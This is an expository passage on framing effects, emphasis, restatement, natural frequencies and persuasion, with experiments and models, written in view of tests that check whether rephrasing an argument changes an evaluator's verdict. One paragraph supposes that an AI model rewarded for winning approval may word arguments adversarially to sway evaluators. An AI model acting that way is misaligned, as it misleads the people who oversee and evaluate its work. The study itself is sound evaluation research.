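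This evidence doesn't show that such inferences cause framing effects, which might come instead from the pleasant associations of a word like "success". Leong and colleagues (2017) tested the causal link directly, in an experiment that McKenzie and colleagues describe. One group rated the value of a basketball player who "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots", and gave higher ratings after "made". A second group read the same descriptions and estimated how many shots a typical player makes. Their estimates tended to be lower after "made" than after "missed". A third group saw the complete record (40% made and 60% missed) along with one of the second group's estimates. This group never saw a one-sided description, but still gave higher ratings when the estimate came from someone who had read "made". So the inferences were enough to produce the effect without the wording. In another experiment,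 people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect for the player but the usual one for a medical treatment, presumably because they already knew how often players score.

### Comparisons and conditionals

A rewriter could reverse many sentences in an argument without changing their logical content. "Girls are just as good as boys at maths" is equivalent to "boys are just as good as girls at maths", but each version makes the group mentioned second sound like the standard. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave 597 participants a report on research showing that the two groups perform equally well, with the comparisons phrased one way or the other. Participants then had to choose which group was naturally more skilled, and afterwards indicated which part of the report had influenced them most. Among the 29% who did not point to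 the comparisons, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard and 35% when girls were. Among the rest, the figures were 51% and 29%. Participants could not answer "neither", so these percentages probably overstate how many people believed in a difference afterwards, but the gaps between the two phrasings show that the order affected which group people chose.

Participants who were better at working out what a speaker's choice of comparison implied, as measured by a separate task, were also more likely to favour the group presented as the standard. This suggests that some framing effects occur because people read well. Reading well doesn't make their conclusion true, since the report was about the groups being equal.

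Conditionals behave similarly. "If a person has genotype A, they have personality X" is logically equivalent to its *contrapositive*, "if a person does not have personality X, they do not have genotype A". McKenzie and Mikkelsen (2000) told participants that everyone has genotype A or B and personality X or Y, and asked them to test either "if A, then X" or its contrapositive, "if Y, then B". Participants then learned about one person with A and X and another with B and Y. Both people fit the hypothesis, but most participants thought the person with the traits it mentioned supported it more strongly.

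This can be reasonable, even though the same evidence must support equivalent hypotheses equally. People tend to state hypotheses in terms of rare events, and finding two rare events together is more informative than finding two common ones. Sher and McKenzie use the hypothesis that dwarfism leads to extra fingers. A person with dwarfism and eleven fingers would be much stronger evidence for it than a person of ordinary height with ten fingers, because most people are of ordinary height and have ten fingers whether or not the hypothesis is true. When participants already knew which traits were rare, the framing effect almost disappeared.

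A rewriter who replaces a conditional with its contrapositive makes no logical error, but might mislead a reader about which cases are unusual. This could affect the reader's verdict on an argument about which evidence to look for next.

### The dispute over "200 people will be saved"

Even the most famous pair of frames may not be equivalent. In a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, 600 people are expected to die from a disease, and participants choose between two programmes. Under one, 200 people will be saved. The other offers a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group reads both programmes described in terms of deaths, so the certain programme becomes one under which 400 people will die. The certain programme was chosen by 72% of those who read about lives saved and only 22% of those who read about deaths.

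In a 2014 paper, the psychologist David Mandel questioned whether "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same outcome when 600 people are at risk. The first could mean that *at least* 200 will be saved, and the second that at least 400 will die. On these readings, the first programme saves between 200 and 600 people and the second saves between 0 and 200, so it would be sensible to prefer the first. In one experiment, Mandel gave participants a similar problem about people in a war-torn region and asked what they took the number in the certain option to mean. Of the participants, 64% chose "at least", 30% chose "exactly" and 6% chose "at most".

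In another experiment, Mandel added the word "exactly" to the certain option. With the original wording, 58% chose the certain programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 26% when they were described as deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The difference halved, but with only about 38 people in each group, the reduction was not statistically significant.

In *Exactly*, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated the experiment with about 98 people in each group and found a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had given his classes the problem every year with "exactly" in the text. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the certain option when it was worded as saving 200 lives, and 25% chose it when it was worded as letting 400 people die.

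Mandel welcomed the replication but replied that the 150 words he had been offered were barely enough to begin a response. He published a longer one, *Framing effects, replications, and scientific inference* (2013). He has also argued that researchers can't establish by arithmetic that participants contradict themselves, and that they need to ask how participants understood the numbers as well as what they chose.

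The larger samples are good evidence that the "at least" reading does not explain the whole effect, because the effect persists when the text rules that reading out. McKenzie and colleagues add that the reading seems implausible for gambles over money, where similar effects occur. But Simmons and Nelson's result doesn't show that people take the number as exact when the word "exactly" is missing. If most of Mandel's participants reported their interpretations accurately, many readers took the original sentences to differ in meaning. A tester who called those sentences equivalent would then have been wrong about their content, even if the difference wasn't the main reason people's choices changed.

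Other repairs have made more difference. The risky option gives both possible outcomes, but the certain option mentions only the people saved or only the people who die. In a 1995 study, Anton Kühberger completed the certain option by adding what would happen to the other 400 people, and participants no longer showed the effect. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* also reports that completing the certain option changes the effect radically. These results are encouraging, but completing the option also makes the two versions more alike, so a tester has less to compare.

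The choice between "saved" and "die" can also reveal a preference. Sher and McKenzie gave participants full descriptions of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then asked them to describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it by the lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If a committee member initially thinks the writer is equally likely to prefer either programme, the probability that the writer prefers the certain one should rise to 63% after reading "saved" and fall to 27% after reading "die".

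That result alone does not justify the usual framing effect. The standard problem describes both programmes in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths, and McKenzie and colleagues note that nobody has established why wording shared by both options should favour one of them. So after decades of work on two short sentences, researchers still disagree about whether they are equivalent and in what sense. Most arguments a tester might want to rephrase are much longer and have not been studied as closely.

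### Can the signal be removed?

If word choice is informative because speakers try to be helpful, it should be less informative when they have a reason not to be. Leong and McKenzie tested this in *Friend or Foe?* with 73 pairs of students. In each pair, a messenger chose between two equivalent descriptions, and a guesser tried to infer the *reference point*, the earlier or usual level that the messenger had seen. For the first 16 rounds, both players scored when the guesser was right, but for the next 16, the messenger scored only when the guesser was wrong.

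During the cooperative rounds, messengers chose their wording according to the reference point, and guessers inferred the reference point from that wording. During the competitive rounds, neither pattern was statistically significant. People can apparently stop sending the signal, and stop trusting it, when their interests conflict. The competitive rounds always came second, though, so practice or boredom may have contributed to the difference.

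Speakers find it harder to avoid revealing information when they have to find their own words. *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication* describes an experiment by Wardlow Lane and colleagues in which speakers had to identify a shape for a partner without revealing another shape that only the speaker could see. When the hidden shape was a large square and the target was a smaller one, speakers often said "the small square". The partner could see only one square, so the word "small" gave away the hidden one. Speakers did this despite instructions not to help the partner guess. Rewriting an argument is more like this task than like choosing between two prepared phrases.

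Speakers may also not know what they are revealing. In another of Honda and colleagues' experiments, participants estimated how much water was in a picture of a nearly empty or nearly full glass, then described a picture of a half-filled glass. After the nearly empty glass, 52% chose "half full", compared with 33% after the nearly full glass. None of the participants whose choice fitted this pattern mentioned the earlier picture as a reason. Asking a rewriter to explain each change would not have uncovered this influence.

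A tester could instead try to make the reader ignore the signal, for example by explaining that the speaker could not choose the words. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tried something similar in six experiments with 1,211 participants. When the speaker seemed less free to choose a frame, the framing effect weakened only sometimes, mostly when the same participants saw both frames. It weakened consistently when the speaker was a competitor. People seem to discount a speaker's wording more readily when they distrust the speaker than when the speaker had no say in it.

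Another option is to state the background fact, such as the usual survival rate, so that readers no longer have to infer it from the phrase "85% survive". But this adds a premise to the text, and the wording may still reveal the author's attitude to the treatment.

### When somebody else rewrites the text

In a rephrasing test, the person or model that chooses the new words is usually not the author, and this affects what the wording signals. In the glass example, suppose the author sees the glass and writes "half empty". A rewriter who has never seen the glass changes this to "half full", which describes the same amount of water. A reader of the original should think there is a 64% chance that the glass was full before. A reader of the new version who takes the words to be the author's will put it at 33%. If the question is whether someone has been drinking from the glass, the verdict may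 well change, even though neither text is manipulative and the reader understood both and reasoned correctly from what they knew.

A reader who knew about the rewriter would reason differently. Suppose that the rewriter swaps the author's phrase for the other one with probability $s$, regardless of the glass's history. The gap between how often "half empty" appears for the two histories was originally $a - b$. After rewriting it is

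$$(a - b)(1 - 2s)$$

With $s = 0.2$, the informed reader's estimate falls from 64% to 58% after "half empty" and rises from 33% to 40% after "half full". With $s = 0.5$, both estimates are 50% and the author's signal is gone. A rewriter who always swaps the phrases preserves the signal in reverse, but only a reader who knows the rule can recover it.

Experiments in *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* found that people describing a fixed situation consistently prefer to mention its larger part. An author may therefore write "85% survive" just because 85 is more than 15, in which case the phrase tells the reader very little about the treatment, and "15% die" is the unusual choice. Suppose that authors write "85% survive" 95% of the time for a treatment that is better than usual and 90% of the time for one that is worse. If the reader initially considers the two equally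 likely, "85% survive" raises the probability of a better treatment only to 51%, while "15% die" lowers it to 33%. So a rewriter who replaces an ordinary phrase with its rarer equivalent can send a much stronger signal than the author did.

In the medical argument, the author writes that the test "flags 9% of people without the disease", which a rewriter could change to "correctly clears 91% of people without the disease". A reader who doesn't know how accurate such tests usually are might infer from the original that 9% is a lot of false alarms, and from the new version that the test is good. The new version could therefore make the reader less willing to accept that a positive result does not by itself justify surgery. If the reader only has to check whether the 9% chance of disease follows from the figures, neither inference is relevant, and the two versions may be information equivalent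 for that purpose.

The rewriter's opinion of the argument can also influence the wording, as the participants' opinions did when they described the research teams. Hiding the original verdict from the rewriter would help a little, but anyone who reads an argument closely enough to restate it will probably form an opinion of it.

One partial solution is to prepare both wordings in advance, choose one by coin toss, and tell the evaluator that the choice was random. The choice then reveals nothing about the author, and an evaluator who believes this has no reason to infer anything from it. McKenzie and colleagues similarly note that random assignment makes the frames in an experiment uninformative, though participants usually aren't thinking about that. Ghasemi and colleagues' results suggest that some readers would still treat the words as a signal even after an explanation. The coin toss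 also removes evidence that the evaluator might properly have used when reading the author's own text.

Whether that loss matters depends on the author. A patient with an honest and knowledgeable doctor benefits from noticing which figure the doctor chose to mention. An evaluator reading an argument by an AI model that was rewarded for winning approval is more like the guesser in the competitive rounds, and has good reason to ignore such hints. A verdict that changes when the argument is rephrased could therefore be reasonable with one author and a sign of misplaced trust with another, even if both wrote the same text.

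## How emphasis changes what an argument says

A rewriter can keep every word of a sentence in place and still seem to change whether it is true, just by moving the stress. The philosopher Fred Dretske discussed such cases in a 1972 article, *Contrastive Statements*. In one of them, Clyde wants to go on living like a bachelor but will inherit a lot of money if he marries by the age of thirty. He finds Bertha, an archaeologist who spends eleven months of the year abroad, and marries her. Now compare two sentences, with capitals for the stress:

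- The reason Clyde MARRIED Bertha was to qualify for the inheritance.
- The reason Clyde married BERTHA was to qualify for the inheritance.

Clyde could have secured the money by marrying anyone, and he chose Bertha because she was often away. The sentence is therefore true with the stress on "married" but false with the stress on "Bertha".

The stressed part of a sentence is its *contrastive focus*. Dretske thought that "Clyde married Bertha" means the same wherever the stress falls, and that stress makes a difference only when the sentence is part of a larger one with a word like "reason" or "because". Roche and Roche, in *Dretske on self-knowledge and contrastive focus*, take him to mean that the truth of the larger sentence depends on which alternatives are relevant, and that the stress helps to determine this. Consider "Clyde lent Alex $300 because that is how much he thought Alex needed".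 With the stress on "$300", the sentence explains why Clyde lent $300 rather than $500. With the stress on "lent", it is supposed to explain why he lent the money rather than giving it away, but the size of Alex's need doesn't explain that.

McHugh (2021), in *Because, focus, and exhaustification*, gives a more exact account. In its simplest form, "$q$ because $p$" is true when

$$p \text{ is enough for } q, \text{ but } r \text{ is not enough for } q$$

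where $r$ is the alternative to $p$ that the stress brings in. Suppose that Sam irons Ali's cashmere jumper, which any ironing would ruin. "The jumper is ruined because Sam IRONED it" contrasts ironing the jumper with leaving it alone, which would have done no harm, so the sentence is true. "The jumper is ruined because SAM ironed it" contrasts Sam with someone else, such as Ali, who would have ruined it too. That sentence is false, although it would be true of a cotton jumper if Ali knew how to iron and Sam didn't.

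The same thing can happen in the medical argument if its author adds, "The reason to do a biopsy before surgery is that most positive results are false." This is a good reason if the stress is on "before", since a biopsy after the operation would come too late. But stressing "biopsy" makes it a poor one, because false positives are a reason to do some further test, not to prefer a biopsy to a second scan. An evaluator could reasonably accept one reading and reject the other. *Causation, Transparency, and Emphasis* (Achinstein, 1975) lists other words that make stress matter, including "cause", "explain", "evidence", "know" and "important", and most arguments use at least one of them.

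Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, disagree with Dretske, at least about causes. "Socrates's drinking the hemlock AT NOON caused his death" sounds false because the hour made no difference. They hold that the sentence is literally true, and that the stress only conveys a false suggestion that he would have survived drinking it at another time. A speaker can withdraw that suggestion without contradiction by adding that the hemlock would have killed him at any hour. "Torturing an innocent person AT NOON is immoral" sounds wrong in the same way, but it is hard to believe that the stress makes it literally false.

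This objection has some force, but it matters less to a tester than to a philosopher of language. If Dretske is right, moving the stress replaces one premise with another. If Montminy and Russo are right, it leaves the premise the same but gives the reader a false suggestion. An evaluator could have good reason to change their verdict in either case. The safer course is to treat the stress in causal and explanatory premises as part of the content, which a rewriter may not move.

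The effect of emphasis is harder to dispute in sentences with the word "only". *Basic Notions of Information Structure* points out that "John only showed Mary the PICTURES" and "John only showed MARY the pictures" have different truth conditions. The first is false if John also showed Mary his letters, and the second is false if he also showed Sue the pictures.

Rewording can also change what an argument takes for granted. A *presupposition* is something a speaker assumes in uttering a sentence, without asserting it. In Montminy and Russo's example, someone who says "Felipe doesn't know the meeting starts at 3pm" assumes that the meeting starts at 3pm and asserts only that Felipe doesn't know it. A rewriter could turn the conclusion of the medical argument into a presupposition by ending the argument with "surgeons often don't know that a positive result does not by itself justify surgery".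 The conclusion is still there, but the author now appears to regard it as settled, and a reader may think about surgeons instead of checking whether the conclusion follows.

### Emphasis in print

Most written arguments don't mark the stress. Achinstein notes that the context often makes it clear, but that a sentence is ambiguous when there are no such clues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, measured how much the text alone reveals. They used English speech in which each word had one of three automatically assigned levels of emphasis. The best model that saw only the text scored 68.8% at predicting these levels, compared with 84.7% for the best model that heard the speech. Language models that simply answered a prompt did no better than a baseline that used each word's most common level, even with 500 examples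 to learn from. A tester therefore shouldn't rely on asking a language model whether a rewrite has moved the stress. (Better prompts might help, and speakers also stress words for reasons other than contrast.)

Writers can use grammar to control emphasis. *It was Mary who stole the bicycle* clearly stresses *Mary*, while *it was the bicycle that Mary stole* clearly stresses *the bicycle*. In *Précis of Events and their Names*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett says that these sentences state different facts on one fine-grained conception of facts, though he is convinced that the difference is unimportant.

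Changing one small word can change which people a sentence draws attention to. *Focus, Polarity and Framing Effects* (Ingram, 2010) describes experiments in which the psychologists Moxey and Sanford gave people a sentence such as "Few of the fans went to the football match" and asked them to write another beginning with "They". After "a few", people tended to write about the fans who went. After "few", they wrote about the fans who stayed away around 60% of the time, and after "not many", around 75%. In another experiment, people who had trouble remembering the exact quantity word tended to recall a different one with the same positive or negative slant.

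In the medical argument, 9 of the 98 people who test positive have the disease. If the author writes that "a few of them have it", readers will probably think about those nine, who may need treatment. With "few of them have it", readers are more likely to think about the other 89, who might have an unnecessary operation.

### Emphasis across a whole argument

Over a whole argument, emphasis depends on how much space the author gives each premise, which premises the author repeats, and which ones end up in subordinate clauses. Compare these two sentences:

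> Although the test flags 9% of people without the disease, it finds 90% of cases.

> Although the test finds 90% of cases, it flags 9% of people without the disease.

Both versions report the same facts, but the conclusion that a positive result does not by itself justify surgery follows naturally only when the false alarms are in the main clause. If they are in the subordinate clause, it comes as a surprise, because the reader expects the test to be recommended.

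In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, Druckman (2001) distinguishes two things that researchers often call by the same name. *Equivalency framing* uses logically equivalent descriptions, such as 95% employment and 5% unemployment. *Emphasis framing* draws attention to some relevant considerations rather than others. For example, people tend to support government spending on the poor when they hear that it helps poor people get ahead, and to oppose it when they hear that it leads to higher taxes. These are different claims, though both may be true.

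By this distinction, "finds 90% of cases" and "misses 10% of cases" are equivalency frames, while "finds 90% of cases" and "flags 89 healthy people" are emphasis frames. The last two facts are both true, but the detection rate makes a positive result look trustworthy and the false alarms make it look doubtful. People who have heard only one of these facts have different evidence from people who have heard only the other, so it isn't surprising if they disagree. A rephrasing test usually falls between the two kinds of framing, since both versions of the argument contain both facts but emphasize them differently. An ideally careful evaluator would weigh the facts the same way in both versions, but a real one may overlook whatever the author has played down.

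Medical researchers use the word *spin* for reporting that overstates the benefits of a treatment. An author can spin a result without writing anything false, for instance by dwelling on a minor measure that improved. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) cites a study that found spin in about 60% of a sample of abstracts from trials whose main result was not statistically significant. It also cites a study of cancer trials in which spin in the abstract made clinicians and researchers more likely to rate a treatment as beneficial. A rewrite that changes the emphasis of such an abstract can therefore make readers' judgments of the treatment more accurate.

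### Saying the same thing twice

People often repeat themselves when they argue. In 30 episodes of the BBC debate programme *Question Time*, analysts classified 43% of the links between statements as restatements and 48% as one statement giving a reason for another. *Rephrasing is not arguing, but it is still persuasive* (Younis, de Oliveira Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) tested whether speakers gain anything from repeating themselves.

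Each participant read 32 statements based on broadcast debates, each two sentences long. The opening sentence stayed the same for everyone, and the researchers varied what came after it. One opening sentence claimed that drones make it possible to carry out very discriminate strikes. The follow-up restated this more specifically (the technology can hit hostile vehicles more precisely), restated it more generally (it can make warfare more precise), gave a new argument about the consequences of investing in drones, or was filler. Separate groups of 180, 179 and 93 people used sliders to rate how persuasive the statement was, how trustworthy the speaker seemed, and how similar the two sentences were in content. These were the average ratings out of 100:

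| Follow-up sentence | Persuasiveness | Trustworthiness | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| More specific restatement | 49.2 | 53.8 | 67.1 |
| More general restatement | 47.2 | 52.1 | 70.7 |
| Argument from consequences | 50.8 | 51.1 | 33.5 |
| Filler | 47.0 | 51.4 | 30.2 |

Participants saw both kinds of restatement as close to the original in content, but the more specific kind made statements more persuasive than filler did and made speakers seem more trustworthy. Younis and colleagues suggest that people are less guarded because they don't notice that a specific restatement works like an argument.

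The effects were only about two points out of 100, and a Bayesian analysis found substantial evidence for the effect on trust but not for the one on persuasiveness. More general restatements, which participants judged closest to the original, did no better than filler on either measure. More specific restatements add something new, such as the hostile vehicles, so their effect may come from the extra detail rather than the repetition. The filler also had little content, which may have made the speakers who used it look evasive.

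These restatements appeared next to the original sentence, whereas in a rephrasing test the rewrite replaces it. The results are therefore most relevant to a rewriter who makes a point twice when the author made it once. They also suggest that a tester shouldn't approve a rewrite just because readers rate it as similar to the original, since people gave a fairly high similarity rating to the kind of restatement that increased their trust in the speaker.

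### Would equal emphasis be neutral?

If emphasis can sway an evaluator, a rewriter might try to emphasize every premise equally. This seems to work when a single fact has two descriptions. Caamaño-Alegre (2021), in *On glasses half full or half empty*, cites experiments in which the framing effect disappeared when people saw both descriptions, such as "75% full" and "25% empty", in words and in pictures.

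To treat premises equally, a rewriter first has to count them, and there may be no single correct count. "The test finds 90% of cases and misses 10%" could be one premise or two. If it counts as two, and the test's false alarm rate is one more, then giving each premise equal space gives the detection rate twice as much space as the false alarm rate.

A bigger problem is that premises differ in importance. The percentage version of the medical argument already gives its three figures nearly equal emphasis, with six to eight words each, and doctors find it harder to understand than the other version. In a longer argument, an author who wants approval could use equal emphasis to hide a weakness. If nineteen premises are routine and one is doubtful, the doubtful one would get only a twentieth of the reader's attention.

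### Emphasis in proportion to importance

A better criterion is that each premise should get attention in proportion to its bearing on the conclusion. In the medical argument, this is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let $p$ be the share of people who have the disease, $s$ the share of cases that the test finds, and $f$ the share of healthy people that it flags. The odds that someone with a positive result has the disease are

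$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{s}{f} = \frac{1}{99} \times \frac{0.90}{0.09} = \frac{10}{99}$$

which is the same 9% chance as before. If the test found every case, the chance would rise only to about 10%. If it flagged 0.9% of healthy people instead of 9%, the chance would be about 50%. If 10% of people had the disease instead of 1%, it would be about 53%. So even a perfect detection rate would hardly affect the case against immediate surgery, while a change in either of the other figures could overturn it. By this criterion, putting "finds 90% of cases" in bold is misleading, and stressing the 89 healthy people flagged is proper, although both phrases are true.

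But a premise's importance depends on the question. Someone still deciding whether to take the test has good reason to care about the share of cases it finds. The most important premise may also be unstated, namely that 9% is too low a chance to justify operating. A rewriter could emphasize that premise only by adding it to the text.

A more general objection is that nobody can apply the criterion without first judging the argument. The rewriter has to decide how much each premise contributes, and then passes that opinion on to the evaluator through the emphasis. Druckman describes a similar difficulty in politics. To show that someone has manipulated voters, a researcher has to work out what the voters would have preferred in other circumstances, and those circumstances are often ill-defined.

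A rewriter can sometimes judge how much a premise matters without judging whether it is true, as in the calculation above. That is much harder when the dispute is about how much the evidence matters. If an argument for an AI model's safety relies on an experiment with a different model, a rewriter can't give the experiment the right emphasis without taking a position on how much it reveals about the first model.

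Clinical trials offer a partial solution. Researchers are supposed to name their main outcome before they see the results, so an editor can tell when an abstract emphasizes a different outcome without having to judge whether the treatment works. Similarly, a tester could ask an argument's author to list the premises the conclusion depends on most before anyone rewrites the argument. A dishonest author might leave out the weakest premise, but the tester could then check whether the conclusion still follows without it.

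## Clarity, understanding and persuasion

A rewrite that makes an argument easier to follow can change a verdict for a good reason, as when the evaluator in the medical example accepted the version that used counts of people instead of percentages. Psychologists have studied this change of format in detail.

### Percentages and counts

In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (1995), Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 problems similar to the medical example. In one problem, 1% of women who attend breast cancer screening have the disease, the test detects 80% of cases, and 9.6% of women without the disease also test positive. The students had to work out what share of women who test positive have cancer (the answer is 7.8%). Each student saw every problem twice, a week apart, in different versions. An answer counted as right only if the number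 was correct and the student's notes showed a valid way of reaching it.

The students got 16% of the problems right when given percentages and 46% when given counts. One reason is that counts require less calculation. A reader who knows that 8 women with cancer and 95 women without it test positive only has to divide 8 by the total, 103, whereas a reader given percentages has to apply Bayes' theorem.

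Adding the total, 103, to the counts made little difference to the students, who then got 50% right. The total of 98 in the count version of the medical argument might be an extra premise, and the students' result suggests that a rewriter worried about adding content could leave it out and keep most of the benefit.

Writing "1% of women" instead of "a probability of 1%" doesn't seem to help. In a second experiment, with 15 students, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found 60 correct solutions out of 540 with the "1% of women" wording and 66 out of 540 with the "probability" wording. So the percentage version of the medical argument uses the harder format, even though it refers to people.

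Later studies agree that counts help, but not on how much. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* tested medical students, and *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* tested managers. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, participants got the figures either in a text or in a tree diagram, which splits the population into branches. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, also cite a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs. These were the shares of right answers:

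| Participants | From percentages | From counts |
|---|---|---|
| Students in Salzburg | 16% | 46% |
| Medical students | 7% | 45% |
| Managers | 20% | 39% |
| People given a text | 6% | 42% |
| People given a tree diagram | 22% | 60% |
| Meta-analysis | 4% | 24% |

Most people in the meta-analysis got the answer wrong even when they were given counts. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) looked at what goes wrong and found that many of their participants turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating. A rewriter can therefore put a problem in an easier form, but readers may not use that form when they work out the answer.

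The clearest format also depends on the question. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, gave 329 medical and psychology students the same information as counts and as a *likelihood ratio*, the number by which a positive result multiplies the odds of disease. After one positive result, 36.2% of the students found the right answer from counts and 21.6% from the likelihood ratio. After two positive results, only 4.9% did so from counts and 10.6% from the ratio. Rewriting the medical argument in counts makes its conclusion easier to check, but may make it harder to see what a second positive test would show.

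Whether a rephrasing is neutral also depends on the evaluator. Fenwick and colleagues point out that a minority of people solve these problems from percentages without help, and that training improves performance in both formats. A statistician may find the two versions of the medical argument equally clear, in which case the count version could be a neutral rephrasing for the statistician but a considerable help to most other people.

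Psychologists disagree about why counts help. One explanation is that human minds adapted to a world in which people met events one at a time and kept a tally. Another is that counts make it obvious which groups are parts of which others. The tree diagrams give the second explanation some support, because they also helped people who were given percentages, raising the share of right answers from 6% to 22%. If the second explanation is correct, a rewriter may be able to make an argument clearer without changing any of its figures.

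Participants in all these experiments had to produce the answer themselves rather than judge an argument, whereas both versions of the medical argument include the answer. The results are therefore a rough guide to how many readers could check the author's figure of 9%. Everyone else has to trust it or, like the evaluator who expected 90%, dismiss it as a mistake.

### A model of understanding and acceptance

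In the late 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire proposed a simple model of how understanding affects persuasion. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) call it one of the milestones of persuasion research. As Chaiken (1980) explains, the model divides persuasion into *reception*, which includes attention and comprehension, and *yielding* to what one has received. The chance of persuading someone is the product of the two:

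$$P(\text{persuaded}) = P(\text{receives}) \times P(\text{yields} \mid \text{receives})$$

If 60% of readers take in a message and half of those yield to it, the message persuades 30% of readers. In this form, the model wrongly implies that nobody accepts an argument without taking it in. In a study by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), the source's expertise was the main influence on students with little personal stake in the issue. Such people may accept an argument without following it.

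The model therefore needs a second term. Let $u$ be the chance that an evaluator understands the argument, $a$ the chance of acceptance by someone who understands it, and $b$ the chance of acceptance by someone who doesn't. The overall chance of acceptance is

$$A = u\,a + (1-u)\,b$$

The model can also compare a good argument with a bad one. The good one could be the medical argument. The bad one could be an argument from the same figures that, because the test finds 90% of cases, a person who tests positive has a 90% chance of having the disease and should have surgery. Suppose people who understand the good argument accept it 90% of the time, people who understand the bad one accept it 10% of the time, and people who don't understand an argument accept it 30% of the time, whether it is good or bad. (These numbers, like the others in this model, are made up.) At first, only 20% of readers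 understand each argument.

One rewriter makes both arguments easier to follow, which raises $u$ from 0.2 to 0.6. Another only makes them sound more professional, which raises $b$ from 0.3 to 0.5. A third makes both changes.

| | Original | Easier to follow | More polished | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good argument | 42% | 66% | 58% | 74% |
| Bad argument | 26% | 18% | 42% | 26% |
| Difference | 16 points | 48 points | 16 points | 48 points |

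Help with understanding makes the good argument more persuasive and the bad one less so, while polish raises both by 16 points. The reason is easy to see from the formula. When only $u$ changes, or only $b$, the change in acceptance is

$$\Delta A = (a-b)\,\Delta u \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Delta A = (1-u)\,\Delta b$$

The effect of better understanding has the same sign as $a-b$, which is positive for the good argument and negative for the bad one. The effect of polish doesn't depend on $a$, so it is the same for both arguments.

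This suggests a way to tell help from polish. A tester can have someone rewrite a good argument and a bad one in the same style and see whether evaluators become better at telling them apart. The difference between the two acceptance rates is $u(a_{\text{good}} - a_{\text{bad}})$, which grows with understanding and doesn't contain $b$. The tester needs both arguments because help and polish can cancel out. In the last column of the table, they leave the bad argument's acceptance rate unchanged, so someone who looked only at that argument would conclude that the rewrite had no effect.

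In the model, readers who don't understand accept both arguments at the same rate, which is unlikely in the medical case. A reader who takes "finds 90% of cases" to mean that a positive result is right nine times in ten will tend to reject the good argument and accept the bad one. Suppose 10% of such readers accept the good argument and 80% accept the bad one. If 20% of all readers understand, 26% accept the good argument and 66% the bad one. If 60% understand, 58% accept the good argument and 38% the bad one. The test still works here, and better understanding can reverse which argument is more popular.

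A more serious problem is that the rewriter may know which argument is good. The rewriter could then describe the good one warmly and the bad one coldly, which could change the verdicts of people who already understood both. This would widen the difference without helping anyone understand, so the tester should hide which is which from the rewriter as far as possible.

### Experiments with hard and easy versions

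Persuasion researchers have run experiments of roughly this kind. *The relation between syntactic complexity and advertising persuasiveness* (Lowrey, 1992) presented strong and weak advertising claims in simple and complex sentences. Complex sentences made the strong claims less persuasive and the weak ones more persuasive. When the sentences were complex, people thought of fewer reasons in favour of a strong claim and fewer objections to a weak one. The model predicts this pattern when $u$ falls.

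Lowrey then tested whether readers of the complex sentences lacked the ability or the motivation to think the claims through. The second experiment varied how involved people were in the subject, and the third put involved people under time pressure. Each only partly confirmed the predictions, so it remains unclear how much of the effect would persist in an evaluator who is trying hard.

Distraction can have a similar effect. Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock reported in 1976 that distracting listeners made a weak message more persuasive and a strong one less persuasive. This helps to reconcile two findings that Chaiken mentions. Better comprehension often increases persuasion, as in work by Alice Eagly in 1974, but so does distraction, which makes it harder for people to criticise what they hear. In the model, understanding increases acceptance when $a > b$ and reduces it when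 $a < b$.

Another experiment shows how hard it is to set up such a comparison. In *The effects of language complexity in a counterattitudinal appeal to laypeople*, Obertynski (1996) had 167 students listen to a speech about plea bargaining, varying the speaker's status, the complexity of the wording and the strength of the arguments. The attempt to vary argument strength failed, so Obertynski could test only the effects of wording and status. Students' attitudes correlated with both their favourable and their unfavourable thoughts about the issue when the wording was simple, but only with their favourable thoughts when it was complex. Obertynski takes this as tentative evidence that the students examined the arguments more closely when they could follow them.

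*Persuasion and Pragmatics* describes a proposed "guru effect", in which people interpret ambiguous material more favourably when it comes from a source they find credible. If so, $b$ could be very high for a respected author, and a rewriter who clarified an obscure text might lower its acceptance rate by showing readers how little content it has.

These experiments support the general idea behind the test but don't show how large the effects would be for other arguments. They also had their own standard of strength. Researchers in this tradition often choose "strong" arguments by checking that they prompt favourable thoughts rather than that they are correct. An evaluator who can tell strong arguments from weak ones in this sense may still miss a mistake that most people find convincing.

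### The feeling of clarity

So far, a clearer argument has meant one that readers understand better. But an argument can also *feel* clear to people who don't understand it. Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, argues that this feeling makes people easy to manipulate. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can't investigate everything fully, so they need some signal that they have thought about a subject enough.
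2. They often use the feeling of clarity as that signal.
3. The feeling can occur without understanding.
4. So anyone who can produce the feeling can get people to stop thinking before they find the flaws.

A manipulator has an advantage because honest authors have to respect the truth, which is often complicated. People who understand a subject can sort new cases easily, see connections and explain things to others. A manipulator can give readers the same sense of mastery by offering a system that makes all of this easy, whether or not it is accurate. If the system feels clear enough, readers won't inspect it thoroughly enough to find its flaws.

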